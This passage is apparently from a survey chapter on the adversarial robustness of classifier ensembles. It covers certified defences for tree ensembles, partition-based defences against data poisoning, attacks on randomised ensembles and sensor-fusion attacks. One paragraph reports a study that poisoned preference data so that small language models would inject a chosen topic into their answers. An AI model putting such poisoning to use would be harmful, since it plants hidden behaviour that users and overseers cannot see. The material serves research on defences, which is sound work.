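Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard problem by restricting the ensemble. They call an ensemble large-spread for a budget *k* if any two thresholds that different trees set on the same feature are more than 2*k* apart. An attacker can move a feature by at most *k* in either direction, a range of width 2*k*, so the range contains thresholds from at most one tree and each feature is useful against at most one tree. The ensemble in the example above is not large-spread, because the thresholds 10 and 12 are only 2 apart and a budget of 2 requires a distance of more than 4.

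Attacks on different trees in a large-spread ensemble change different features, so they neither help nor hinder each other. For an odd number *m* of trees that take a majority vote, Calzavara and colleagues check an input as follows:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it answer wrongly, and set aside any tree that needs more than the budget.
2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees remain, the ensemble is robust on this input.
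3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 trees with the smallest changes and combine those changes. An attack exists exactly when the combined change is within the budget.

The size of the combined change depends on the norm. Under ℓ1, which adds up the changes to all features, and ℓ0, which counts the features that change, it is the sum of the sizes of the changes each tree needs. Under ℓ2, its square is the sum of their squares, and under ℓ∞ it is the largest of them. Choosing the trees that need the smallest changes first is optimal under all of these norms, because replacing a tree with one that needs a larger change can never make the combined change smaller. The check takes little longer than reading through the trees once and sorting them.

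Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool each of five trees have ℓ1 norms of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9. The attacker needs three wrong votes, and fooling the three weakest trees takes a perturbation of norm 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Fooling only the weakest tree takes a norm of 1 but leaves the vote at 4 to 1. If the same five numbers were ℓ2 norms, the attack would need a norm of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and under ℓ∞ it would need 2.

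Making the weakest tree impossible to fool would raise the ℓ1 total only from 5 to 8, because the attacker would switch to the tree that takes a perturbation of 4 to fool. Strengthening the tree that is hardest to fool would not change the total. These totals are exact only if the trees' thresholds are far enough apart for the budget. At a budget of 5, they must be more than 10 apart.

### The price of spreading the thresholds

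Ordinary training doesn't produce large-spread ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained with standard software, any two trees broke the condition, because the trees reused a few important features with the same thresholds. Finding a suitable subset of a given size is also NP-hard, even when one exists. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train more trees than they need, start with a random one, and repeatedly add the tree that conflicts with the current set on the fewest features. When two thresholds are too close, they move them apart by a random amount. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, they discard the new tree. They can also divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each group, so that trees from different groups never conflict.

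They tested the result on four two-class tasks: telling T-shirts from dresses in Fashion-MNIST, 2s from 6s in MNIST, malware from harmless programs (the REWEMA dataset), and spam web pages from ordinary ones. The table compares ensembles of 101 trees at the largest ℓ∞ budget for each task, which was 0.0006 for web spam and 0.015 for the others. Robustness is robust accuracy, computed exactly instead of measured by an attack. A ± marks cases where the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

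| Task | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary forest | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 96% | 92% | 51% ± 1 | 89% |
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 67% ± 5 | 94% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The image tasks gained a great deal of robustness with little or no loss of accuracy, but the security tasks lost much more accuracy. On malware, the error rate without any attack rose from 2% to 12%, and the large-spread ensemble of 101 trees was no more accurate than an ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees. On web spam, accuracy fell by nine points and robustness rose by one. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss acceptable, but a company that scans millions of harmless files might disagree. At smaller budgets, the loss on web spam was three to five points, since the thresholds didn't have to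 move as far, while on malware it stayed at nine.

Checking became much faster. On MNIST, with limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image, an existing verifier called SILVA took 14,448 seconds to check the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided. The new procedure took 129 seconds to check the large-spread forest and decided every image. Raising SILVA's time limit to ten minutes per image still left 166 undecided. The two tools checked different forests, so part of the speedup comes from the training, not the procedure. Training took up to 1,835 seconds, but a defender has to train only once.

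### Boosted trees, where cost and gain differ

Many tree ensembles used in practice are boosted. Each tree outputs a score instead of a vote, and the ensemble compares the sum of the scores with a threshold. Fooling one tree may then shift the sum much more than fooling another, which breaks the condition that every member counts equally.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tree that assigns an input a score of 0.2. Adding 1 to one feature would raise the score to 0.3, while adding 5 to another would raise it to 0.8. Which change is better depends on how far the ensemble's total score is from the threshold and on the changes available in the other trees.

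Attacking the trees that need the fewest feature changes first can miss a successful attack. Suppose the attacker may change three features, and the total score is 0.5 below the threshold. The attacker can gain 0.1 from one tree by changing one feature, 0.3 from a second tree by changing two, or 0.7 from a third by changing three. Attacking the first two trees uses all three changes and gains only 0.4, while attacking the third alone gains enough to succeed.

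This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The items are the leaves the attacker could reach, the weight of a leaf is the change it requires, and its value is the gain in score. The attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree. The solution in the 2024 paper fills in a table, one tree at a time, with the highest gain possible from the first *i* trees at each amount of budget. This is fast when the budget is a small whole number, such as three features. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, where changes can be fractions, the tester first has to round them to whole units, and finer units make the table larger. If the tester rounds the changes down and the budget up, the check may raise false alarms but never misses an attack.

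Even for large-spread ensembles, the problem is NP-hard under all these norms except ℓ∞, so no method is likely to be fast in every case. Under ℓ∞, attacks on different features don't use up each other's budget, so the attacker can take the best reachable leaf in every tree, and the check takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble.

Boosting also reduced the loss of accuracy. Against ℓ∞ attackers, large-spread boosted ensembles were as accurate as ordinary ones on all three datasets tested, and against ℓ0 and ℓ1 attackers they lost at most three points. They were usually at least as robust, too. On MNIST, when the attacker could change any three pixels, the large-spread ensemble was provably robust on 96% of images, while the ordinary one was robust on at most 65%. A clear exception was Fashion-MNIST at the largest ℓ1 budget, where the large-spread ensemble was robust on 66% of images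 and the ordinary one on 72%. Calzavara and colleagues attributed such cases to large-spread models that were noticeably smaller.

The speed advantage also varied. Checking 500 Fashion-MNIST images at the largest ℓ∞ budget took 4 seconds instead of 3,448, but on MNIST, SILVA was at least as fast.

### Members that learn from separate data

Trees need special training before attacks on them stop interfering with one another. When the attacker corrupts training data instead of the input, the defender can get the same separation by training each member on a separate part of the data, as Levine and Feizi do in Deep Partition Aggregation.

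For this separation to hold, the defender can't assign samples to slices by their position in a list, because inserting one sample would then shift all the later ones and could change every member. For images, Levine and Feizi choose the slice with a hash that adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of slices. An attacker who knows this can put a poisoned image in any slice by adjusting a few pixels, but the certificate already allows for that. Training must also be repeatable, because a member that came out differently each time could change its vote without any poisoning. Levine and Feizi sort each slice before training and fix the random seed, using a different seed for each member so that the members' errors are less alike.

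The certificate then follows from the vote gap. If an attacker needs to change three votes, the certificate guarantees that the decision survives two inserted or removed samples. This assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample can make a member vote for whatever class the attacker likes. Every member therefore counts as needing one sample to change, and only the number of members the attacker must change matters.

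If the attacker can only change labels, the defender can do better. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case trains every member on all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own slice. An image's slice doesn't depend on its label, so a flipped label affects one member instead of two. For at least half of the test images, the prediction provably survived over 600 flipped labels on MNIST, over 300 on CIFAR-10, and 176 on a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes.

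A certificate that only counts members can never exceed half the number of members, so the defender has reason to split the training data into many small slices. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, point out that this works on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images allow 1,000 slices of about 50 images each, but fails on Cora-ML, a standard dataset for classifying the nodes of a graph. Splitting Cora-ML's labels into 281 slices leaves each member with about four labelled examples for seven classes, and the certificate still could not exceed 140 label flips. With only 80 slices, the ensemble's accuracy was already close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues recover much of the lost accuracy by having each member generate extra labels from its own slice before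 the final training. The certificate still holds because the extra labels depend only on that slice.

The worst-case assumption also makes the certificate pessimistic. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested this on small language models trained on preference data, which records which of two answers people preferred. The attack altered 10% of the data to inject a chosen topic into the models' answers. With "Trump" as the topic, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against an ensemble of 20. Counting votes could guarantee an ensemble of that size protection against at most ten poisoned samples, yet the ensemble withstood a far larger attack. This result covers only one attack, and a better one might succeed with far fewer samples.

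### Pricing each member separately

EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces the worst-case assumption with the number of labels an attacker must flip in each member's slice to make that member vote for a given class. They then look for the set of vote changes that alters the ensemble's decision with the fewest total flips. Because the slices are disjoint, flips in one slice don't affect the other members, so the total is the sum of the flips needed for each member.

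Suppose five members vote 3 to 2 between two classes, and the three majority members need 4, 7 and 9 flipped labels to switch to the other class. The result changes if one of them switches. The old certificate assumes that a single flipped label could make a member switch, so it guarantees that the decision survives 0 flips. Switching a majority member actually takes at least 4 flips, so the new certificate guarantees 3. If the other two members had also voted with the majority, and needed 5 and 12 flips to switch, the attacker would have to switch three members, which takes at least 4 + 5 + 7 = 16 flips. The new certificate would then guarantee 15 and the old one 2.

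With two classes, every changed vote shifts the margin by the same amount, so it is optimal to start with the members that need the fewest flipped labels. With three or more classes, a changed vote can shift the margin between two classes by one or two. Suppose seven members vote 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, and cat wins ties. Dog trails cat by two votes, so it must gain three on cat to win. Changing a cat vote to dog gains dog two votes on cat, while changing a cat vote to fox, or the fox vote to dog, gains it one. The numbers of flipped labels needed to change the members' votes are as follows.

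| Member | Current vote | Cost of moving to dog | Cost of moving to fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | cat | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | cat | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | cat | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | dog | none | 8 |
| 6 | dog | none | 10 |
| 7 | fox | 4 | none |

Making dog win takes at least 9 flips, 6 to move member 1 to dog and 3 to move member 2 to fox. The vote is then 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 2 for fox. Making fox win takes at least 12 flips, which move members 1 and 2 to fox. The smallest successful attack therefore takes 9 flips, so the certificate guarantees the prediction against 8 flips, while the old certificate guarantees it against 1.

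Two shortcuts would give false guarantees here, since 9 flips are enough to change the ensemble's prediction. A tester who considered only moves to dog would choose members 1 and 7, for 10 flips, and guarantee that the ensemble withstands 9. A tester who started with the moves that needed the fewest flips would choose member 2 to fox, member 7 to dog and member 1 to dog, for 13 flips, and guarantee that it withstands 12.

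Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve this as a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which the solver picks exactly one option for each member. A member that votes for cat can stay, move to the rival, or move to whichever other class is cheapest. A member that votes for a third class can stay or move to the rival. The solver goes through the members one at a time, updating a table of the lowest cost for each number of votes gained. For each rival class, the running time grows with the square of the number of members.

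The solver also works on a simpler problem, requiring only that the rival overtake the original winner, not that it beat every other class. If another class ends up ahead of both, the attack has still changed the decision, so that class's own cheapest attack costs no more. Taking the minimum over all rivals therefore gives the same answer as the full problem, which would take exponential time to solve directly.

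### How many labels one member can withstand

The method needs each member's costs, which are very hard to compute for ordinary neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use infinitely wide networks. As a network gets wider, its training behaves more like a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on how similar each training image is to the test image, as measured by the neural tangent kernel.

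Under the paper's training settings, the weights don't depend on the labels. Each label therefore adds a fixed amount to the member's score, and flipping the label reverses the sign of that amount. Suppose there are two classes and five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −2, for a score of 8. Flipping the label that contributes 4 brings the score to 0, and also flipping the one that contributes 3 brings it to −6, so changing this member's prediction takes two flips. Every flip counts equally, so flipping the labels with the largest contributions first minimizes the number of flips.

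With more than two classes, computing the exact size of the smallest attack that moves a member to one particular class is again NP-hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound instead, and in their experiments the resulting bounds for the ensemble mostly matched. The lower bound is enough for a valid certificate, and the upper bound shows how much robustness the certificate might be missing.

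### Fewer members, stronger guarantees

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 members could withstand a median of 219 flipped labels across the correctly classified test images, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000 members of the same kind. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report this as an improvement of up to 26.5% with a hundredth of the members. The old certificate could never guarantee more than 5 flips for an ensemble of 10. The difference was larger on MNIST, where 12 members withstood 356 flips and 1,200 members withstood 82.

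Levine and Feizi's older method certifies at least half of all CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flips, a higher guarantee than the 219. Mohgaonkar and colleagues extracted image features with the same pretrained model but used a different classifier on top of them, so the 26.5% measures the effect of partitioning on one kind of member, not the progress of the best available defence.

The advantage of fewer members also depends on how hard each one is to change. These results come from strong regularisation, a training penalty that stops a few labels from having much influence. With very weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, the median grew almost in proportion to the number of members, as expected from the old theory. One or two flips could change a member even when its slice was large, so the worst-case assumption was nearly true and measuring how many flips each member needed added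 little. The same happens with any kind of member once the slices are small enough, and the new certificate then equals the old one.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also asked whether the defender should partition the data at all. In several of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than the corresponding ensemble. In telling MNIST 1s from 7s, the single model still had close to 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble, with ten members, reached 0%.

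*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a reason to keep partitioning. If the conjecture is true, the number of clean samples that the best possible learner needs limits how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate. Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit when its members use such a learner. A constant factor still leaves room for a single model to do several times better at practical sizes, so the two positions are compatible. The conjecture also covers attackers who can insert any samples, whereas EnsembleCert's experiments cover only flipped labels.

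### Limits of the measured costs

The exact results apply to infinitely wide networks. The output of a finite network whose narrowest layer has width *w* differs from the kernel method's by an amount that shrinks roughly as ln(*w*)/√*w*, with high probability. A certificate for the infinite network therefore holds only approximately for a finite one, and an attacker might exploit the difference on inputs where the vote or a member's score is close. Some of the experiments also need regularisation strong enough to fix the weights in advance, which can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that it remained competitive.

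They also tried the method with finite linear networks on CIFAR-10. They used an existing technique to track how far a given number of flipped labels could move each network's parameters during training, which gave a safe lower bound on the number of flips needed to change each member's prediction. The ensemble's certified accuracy was again substantially higher than under the old certificate. The calculation was slow, so they tested only small ensembles, and the technique's bounds are too loose for most larger networks.

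The knapsack step takes longer as the ensemble grows. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took about 5 seconds with 50 members and almost two minutes with 500. EnsembleCert could in principle also cover attackers who alter training images rather than labels. The knapsack step only needs the number of changes required to switch each member's vote to each class, but no one has yet found an efficient way to compute those numbers for altered images.

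## When one member is picked at random

Some ensemble defences pick one member at random to answer each query. Only that member runs, so an ensemble of five needs no more compute per query than a single model. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call such a system a randomised ensemble. They assume that the draw does not depend on the input, because otherwise an attacker could adjust the input until the system picked a convenient member.

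Let α₁, …, α_M be the probabilities of drawing each of the *M* members. The expected accuracy on an input x is

L(x) = α₁ · 1[member 1 is right on x] + … + α_M · 1[member M is right on x],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If every member is right, L is 1. Fooling member *i* alone lowers it by exactly α_i, so one member is always enough to do some harm. No threshold protects the rest, as it would in a vote, but the harm from one member can't exceed its selection probability.

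The attacker wants the single change to the input that fools the members with the highest combined probability of being picked, which may not include the most likely member. If three members have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, fooling only the first leaves an expected accuracy of 0.60, while fooling the other two leaves 0.40.

### The case for choosing at random

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats defence as a game in which the defender picks a classifier, the attacker picks a change for every input, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of fixed choices that neither side wants to alter. Whichever attack the defender trains against, a different attack becomes the best one afterwards.

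They then prove that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the classifier, builds a second classifier that does as well as possible under that attack, and uses the first most of the time and the second otherwise. Attacks on one tend to fail on the other. In their toy example, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but creates four new ones, which leaves seven. With an equal mixture of two classifiers, two of the original attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

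This theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized for changing inputs. In one version, the penalty is a fixed λ for each altered input, and the second classifier's selection probability must be below λ. Fooling only the second classifier then always gains the attacker less than the penalty. An ordinary robustness test has no penalty for changes within the budget, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

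Pinot and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10. Their method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), trains one network on adversarial examples and a second, in the ordinary way, on images built to fool the first. The system used the first network 80% of the time. Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the pair kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model, a gain of 13 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the experiment with the same kind of attack and found a gain of about 15 points. The pair lost three points of accuracy on unaltered images.

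A simpler argument is that the attacker cannot know which model will answer. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) builds a network by drawing each of its *L* layers from one of *M* trained copies. This gives M^L possible networks, so the one the attacker used has a 1/M^L chance of being drawn again. The method averages the outputs of ten draws instead of using one, but the reasoning is the same.

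The argument would hold only if an input that fools one network rarely fooled the others. With two copies, as in their tests, any two sampled networks share half their layers on average. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, their accuracy was 70.9% when the attacker used one sampled network and 60.2% with 15, so even this short attack worked better when it covered more of the possible networks.

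### Why gradient attacks miss

Pinot and colleagues accounted for the random selection in their tests by running PGD on the average of the members' losses, weighted by each member's selection probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this method can still fail to find an attack when one exists.

The analysis starts with linear two-class members, where member *i* scores an input as w_i · x + b_i. The gradient of the averaged loss points along the sum of α_i λ_i w_i, where λ_i is one minus the probability member *i* gives the true class. A single linear model with that sum as its weights would produce the same step. PGD is attacking this averaged model, which may not be in the ensemble, and an input that fools it may not fool any real member.

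Suppose the input is a single number x, two members score it as x + 1 and 1 − x, and the system picks each half the time. A positive score is correct. The input starts at 0, where both members score 1 and are right, and the attacker may change it by up to 1.2. Raising x raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the averaged gradient is zero and PGD stays at 0. But moving x to 1.1 gives scores of 2.1 and −0.1, which fools the second member and halves the expected accuracy. Moving x to −1.1 fools the first member instead, and no value of x fools both.

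If the ensemble averaged the two scores instead, it would be safe, because the average is 1 for every x. The cancellation that misleads an attacker about an averaged ensemble does protect it here, but not when the ensemble uses only one member's score.

Dbouk and Shanbhag use a general form of this pair to prove that PGD on the averaged loss is inconsistent. They call an attack consistent if it finds a harmful change whenever every member is right and the budget allows one. The proof assumes the attack starts where the gradients cancel. As with the averaged members D and E, PGD would succeed here from a random start, such as 0.3.

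A random start doesn't always help. Suppose the input (u, v) starts at (0, 0), the two members score it as 1 − u and 1 − v, and the attacker may move it an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.2. Moving it to (1.2, 0) fools the first member and gives an averaged loss of 0.56. The averaged loss is higher, at 0.62, when u = v = 0.85, but both members still score 0.15 there and classify the input correctly. PGD climbs to this second point, so it maximises the averaged loss without fooling either member.

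The same conflict appeared in real networks. For a BAT pair of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, PGD on the averaged loss reduced accuracy to 61.10%. Accuracy was 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten random restarts. Restarts can only raise the loss that PGD reaches, yet they made the attack slightly weaker.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, had already warned that an attack on the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. They used a loss that drops to zero once a member is wrong, so that member no longer influences the attack. For linear members, they proved that minimising this loss gets as close as desired to the best attack, provided some allowed change fools every member. In the two-dimensional example, no allowed change fools both members, because that takes a distance of 1.41, and minimising their loss also leads to the useless point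 in the middle. They report that the method still worked well in experiments where no allowed change could fool every member.

### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It checks the expected accuracy itself after each move. For linear members, it works as follows:

1. Start with the unaltered input and order the members from the most to the least likely to answer.
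2. Take the first member and find the distance to its decision boundary and the direction that reaches the boundary soonest.
3. Add a move in that direction to the change found so far, then rescale the result to use the whole budget. If the boundary is within the budget, make the new move large enough that the rescaled change fools this member.
4. Compute the expected accuracy. Keep the new change if the accuracy has not risen, and otherwise go back to the previous change.
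5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining member.

In the one-dimensional example, ARC first moves x to −1.2 and fools the first member. It then moves x to 1.2, which fools the second member but makes the first correct again. Expected accuracy is 50% in both places, so ARC keeps the second change.

Neural networks are not linear, so ARC treats each one as linear around the current image, takes smaller steps and goes through the members repeatedly (20 times on CIFAR-10). Finding the nearest boundary means computing a gradient for every rival class, which is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, checking only the four rivals with the highest scores cut the running time from 50 minutes to under four. Measured accuracy changed from 17.32% to 17.45%.

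Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for linear members, which guarantees that it finds some harmful change, but not necessarily the most harmful one. Suppose three members are picked with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the attacker can fool either the first alone or the other two together. ARC fools the first member, which lowers expected accuracy to 0.6. If its move against the second member fools only that one, accuracy would rise to 0.7, so ARC rejects the move. It rejects its move against the third for the same reason, and never finds the change that fools both and lowers accuracy to 0.4.

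### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT pairs on four datasets and chose the selection probabilities that looked best under PGD on the averaged loss. On CIFAR-10 this gave the first network a probability of about 0.9. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Single adversarially trained model, PGD | BAT pair, PGD on averaged loss | BAT pair, ARC |
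|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

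Every pair looked more robust than the single model under the old attack and less robust under ARC. The comparison slightly exaggerates the second result, because ARC is also a little stronger than PGD against one model. The single ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 had 42.36% accuracy under ARC, so the pair was worse by less than two percentage points, rather than the five suggested by the single model's PGD result. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the selection probability, the best choice under ARC was always to use only the first network.

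BAT pairs are weak because of the second network. It resists images built against the first, as it was trained to, but ARC fooled it on every test image when attacking it alone. A tester could have found most of the problem without ARC by attacking the first network and, on images where that fails, attacking the second. Based on the members' separate accuracies under ARC, this would leave the ResNet-20 pair with at most 44% accuracy when the first network is picked 90% of the time, far below the 61.10% measured with PGD on the averaged loss.

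Other ensembles had the same weakness. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested one that picked at random from three DVERGE networks. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on images built against the others but none on images built against itself. PGD on the averaged loss reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, about the same as the single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

Randomising among members that are all robust did better. With eight networks that each had about 62% robust accuracy under an ℓ2 budget, randomising did produce a gain under ARC, but it was less than three points.

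### How much random choice can gain

In a follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random choice helps. For two members, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be their robust accuracies. Let *s* be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same change. Random choice beats the better member if and only if *s* is greater than the difference between *a*₁ and *a*₂. The best choice is then a fair coin, with a robust accuracy of

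(a₁ + a₂ + s) / 2.

If both members have 50% robust accuracy and *s* is 10%, choosing between them with a coin toss gives 55% robust accuracy. If the condition fails, the defender can do no better than always using the stronger member. An uneven split such as 90/10 is never better than the best of these two options.

The formula also gives an upper limit on BAT's robust accuracy. If the attacker can always fool the second member, *a*₂ is zero, and *s* can be at most 1 − *a*₁, because the attacker can't fool the first member on a fraction *a*₁ of the images. The coin toss then gives at most 50%. The ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10 therefore could not have had 61.10% robust accuracy. Pinot and colleagues' pair could not have had 55% either, if its second network was as weak as the one in the replication.

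The same check shows that ARC missed some attacks. On SVHN, ARC reduced the first network's robust accuracy to 49.01% and the second's to 0%, so the pair's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%, but ARC left the pair with 52.01%. A tester can run this check on any pair after attacking its members separately.

With more members, let η_k be the *k*-th lowest adversarial risk among them, where risk is one minus robust accuracy. The randomised ensemble's risk is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. If an attacker can fool each of three members on 60% of images, the ensemble's risk is at least 20%, and it can be that low only if no single change to an image fools two members. This is unlikely, because changes that fool one member often fool others.

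Random choice is also never worse than the worst member, but averaging can be. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two members that score a point (u, v) as u + v and u − v, where a positive score is correct. On the point (−1, 2) the scores are 1 and −3, and on (−1, −2) they are −3 and 1. Each member is right on one of the two points, so random choice is right half the time. The scores add up to −2 on both points, so averaging is wrong on both. In the earlier one-dimensional example, averaging was safe and random choice was not, so neither rule is more robust for every set of members.

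BARRE, a training method based on the theory, trains members one after another on adversarial examples built against the whole randomised ensemble, including the member in training, so that no member is as easy to fool as BAT's second network. It also adjusts the probability of picking each member. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE reached 47.35% robust accuracy, compared with 41.99% for one adversarially trained network. Five networks adversarially trained separately reached 45.77%, so most of the gain came from having several robust members.

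Four ResNet-18 networks trained with BARRE kept 52.13% accuracy under attack. MRBoost, a method for training ensembles that average their members' outputs, reached 52.15% with the same number of networks but needed four times as much computation per query. In these results, the strongest argument for picking a member at random is that it takes less computation.

These tests used a version of ARC that visits the members in random order. The original version always favours the first member when all are equally likely to answer. Random order lowered measured accuracy by a further 0.7 to 1.5 points on nine ensembles.

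### Random choice against a fixed vote

In a two-class problem, a defender with unlimited resources can always find a fixed rule that is at least as robust as picking a member at random. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) examines this comparison, on which earlier findings conflicted.

With two classes, let p(x) be the total probability of the members that pick class 1 on input x. Answering class 1 with probability p(x) is equivalent to drawing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and answering class 1 whenever p(x) exceeds it. Each fixed threshold gives a weighted vote of the members. Whatever the threshold, the attacker's best move is to raise p(x) as far as possible if the true class is 2, or lower it as far as possible if the true class is 1. The randomised ensemble's risk is therefore the average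 of the risks of these votes, so at least one vote has a risk no higher than the ensemble's. Using that vote requires running every member on every query.

The argument fails with three or more classes, because the change that best helps one rival class may not help another. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied that case for discrete data distributions in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that randomisation can be crucial to robustness there.

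### Searching for the worst change

Testing a randomised ensemble remains hard because the number of groups of members that one change to the input might fool grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear members with two classes. Perdomo and Singer had proved a similar result and shown that the problem is tractable if the number of linear members is small and fixed. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) uses general-purpose constraint and optimisation solvers to find the best attack exactly, or to prove that none succeeds often enough.

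Newer attacks look for better approximate answers. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) define two properties that an attack on a randomised ensemble should have. Roughly, effectiveness means finding a harmful change if one exists, and maximality means not stopping while the attacker could fool another member as well. They show that existing attacks lack at least one of these properties. Their own attack has guarantees when the members are linear two-class classifiers, and they tested it on real datasets.

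If the attacker doesn't know the selection probabilities, Perdomo and Singer recommend that the attacker randomise too. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who always moves x to 1.1 fails completely if the system only uses the first member. An attacker who picks 1.1 or −1.1 with equal probability fools each member half the time, so expected accuracy is 50% whatever the selection probabilities are.

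Recent defences also use randomness against attackers who see only the system's answers. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes RESSAP, which trains classifiers on different subsets of the input features and lets a random few answer each query. The attacker must locate the decision boundary from answers that can change when a query is repeated. The paper measures robustness by the number of queries needed to find an input that evades detection, and reports a significant improvement on synthetic data.

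Expected accuracy assumes a single attempt, so it doesn't measure how many queries an attacker needs. An input that fools the system on one draw in ten has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. If the attacker needs only one success and failed attempts have no consequences, a member that is rarely selected can still be worth attacking.

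## When members have separate inputs or read each other's answers

Most of the attacks described so far altered one input that every member shared. When members have separate inputs, as with cameras and lidar, or when language models debate a question, an attacker can take over only one member. In both settings, the damage can be far out of proportion to the number of compromised members.

### Where a system combines its sensors

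Cheng and colleagues classify camera-lidar systems by where they combine the two data streams. In decision-level (late) fusion, the system combines the outputs of separate models. In feature-level (intermediate) fusion, a network extracts numerical features from each stream and merges them, and a single detector finds objects in the merged features. Most advanced detectors use feature-level fusion because it is more accurate. Data-level fusion uses features from one stream to enrich the other stream's data, for example by attaching image features to lidar points.

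Suppose a late-fusion system gives the camera model a weight of 0.3 and the lidar model 0.7, and reports an object when the weighted score exceeds 0.5. Both models give a pedestrian a score of 0.9. If an attacker forces the camera score to 0, the total is still 0.63 and the system detects the pedestrian. If the attacker forces the lidar score to 0 instead, the total falls to 0.27 and the system misses the pedestrian. A designer who gives lidar more weight because it is more reliable therefore makes it the better target. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why an earlier attack on Baidu's Apollo driving system succeeded through lidar alone.

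Intermediate fusion has no such limit. If each merged feature is a weighted sum of camera and lidar features, changing one camera feature by Δ changes the merged feature by *w*Δ, where *w* is the learned weight on that camera feature. Unlike a score, Δ doesn't have to stay between 0 and 1. The lidar features are still correct, but the later layers receive only the weighted sum.

### Attacking detectors through the camera

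Lidar provides most of the accuracy of the detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked. One of their targets, BEVFusion-PKU, had a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1 averaged over object classes) of 0.227 with the camera alone, 0.649 with lidar alone and 0.679 with both. Random noise in the lidar data also hurt fusion detectors much more than noise in the images.

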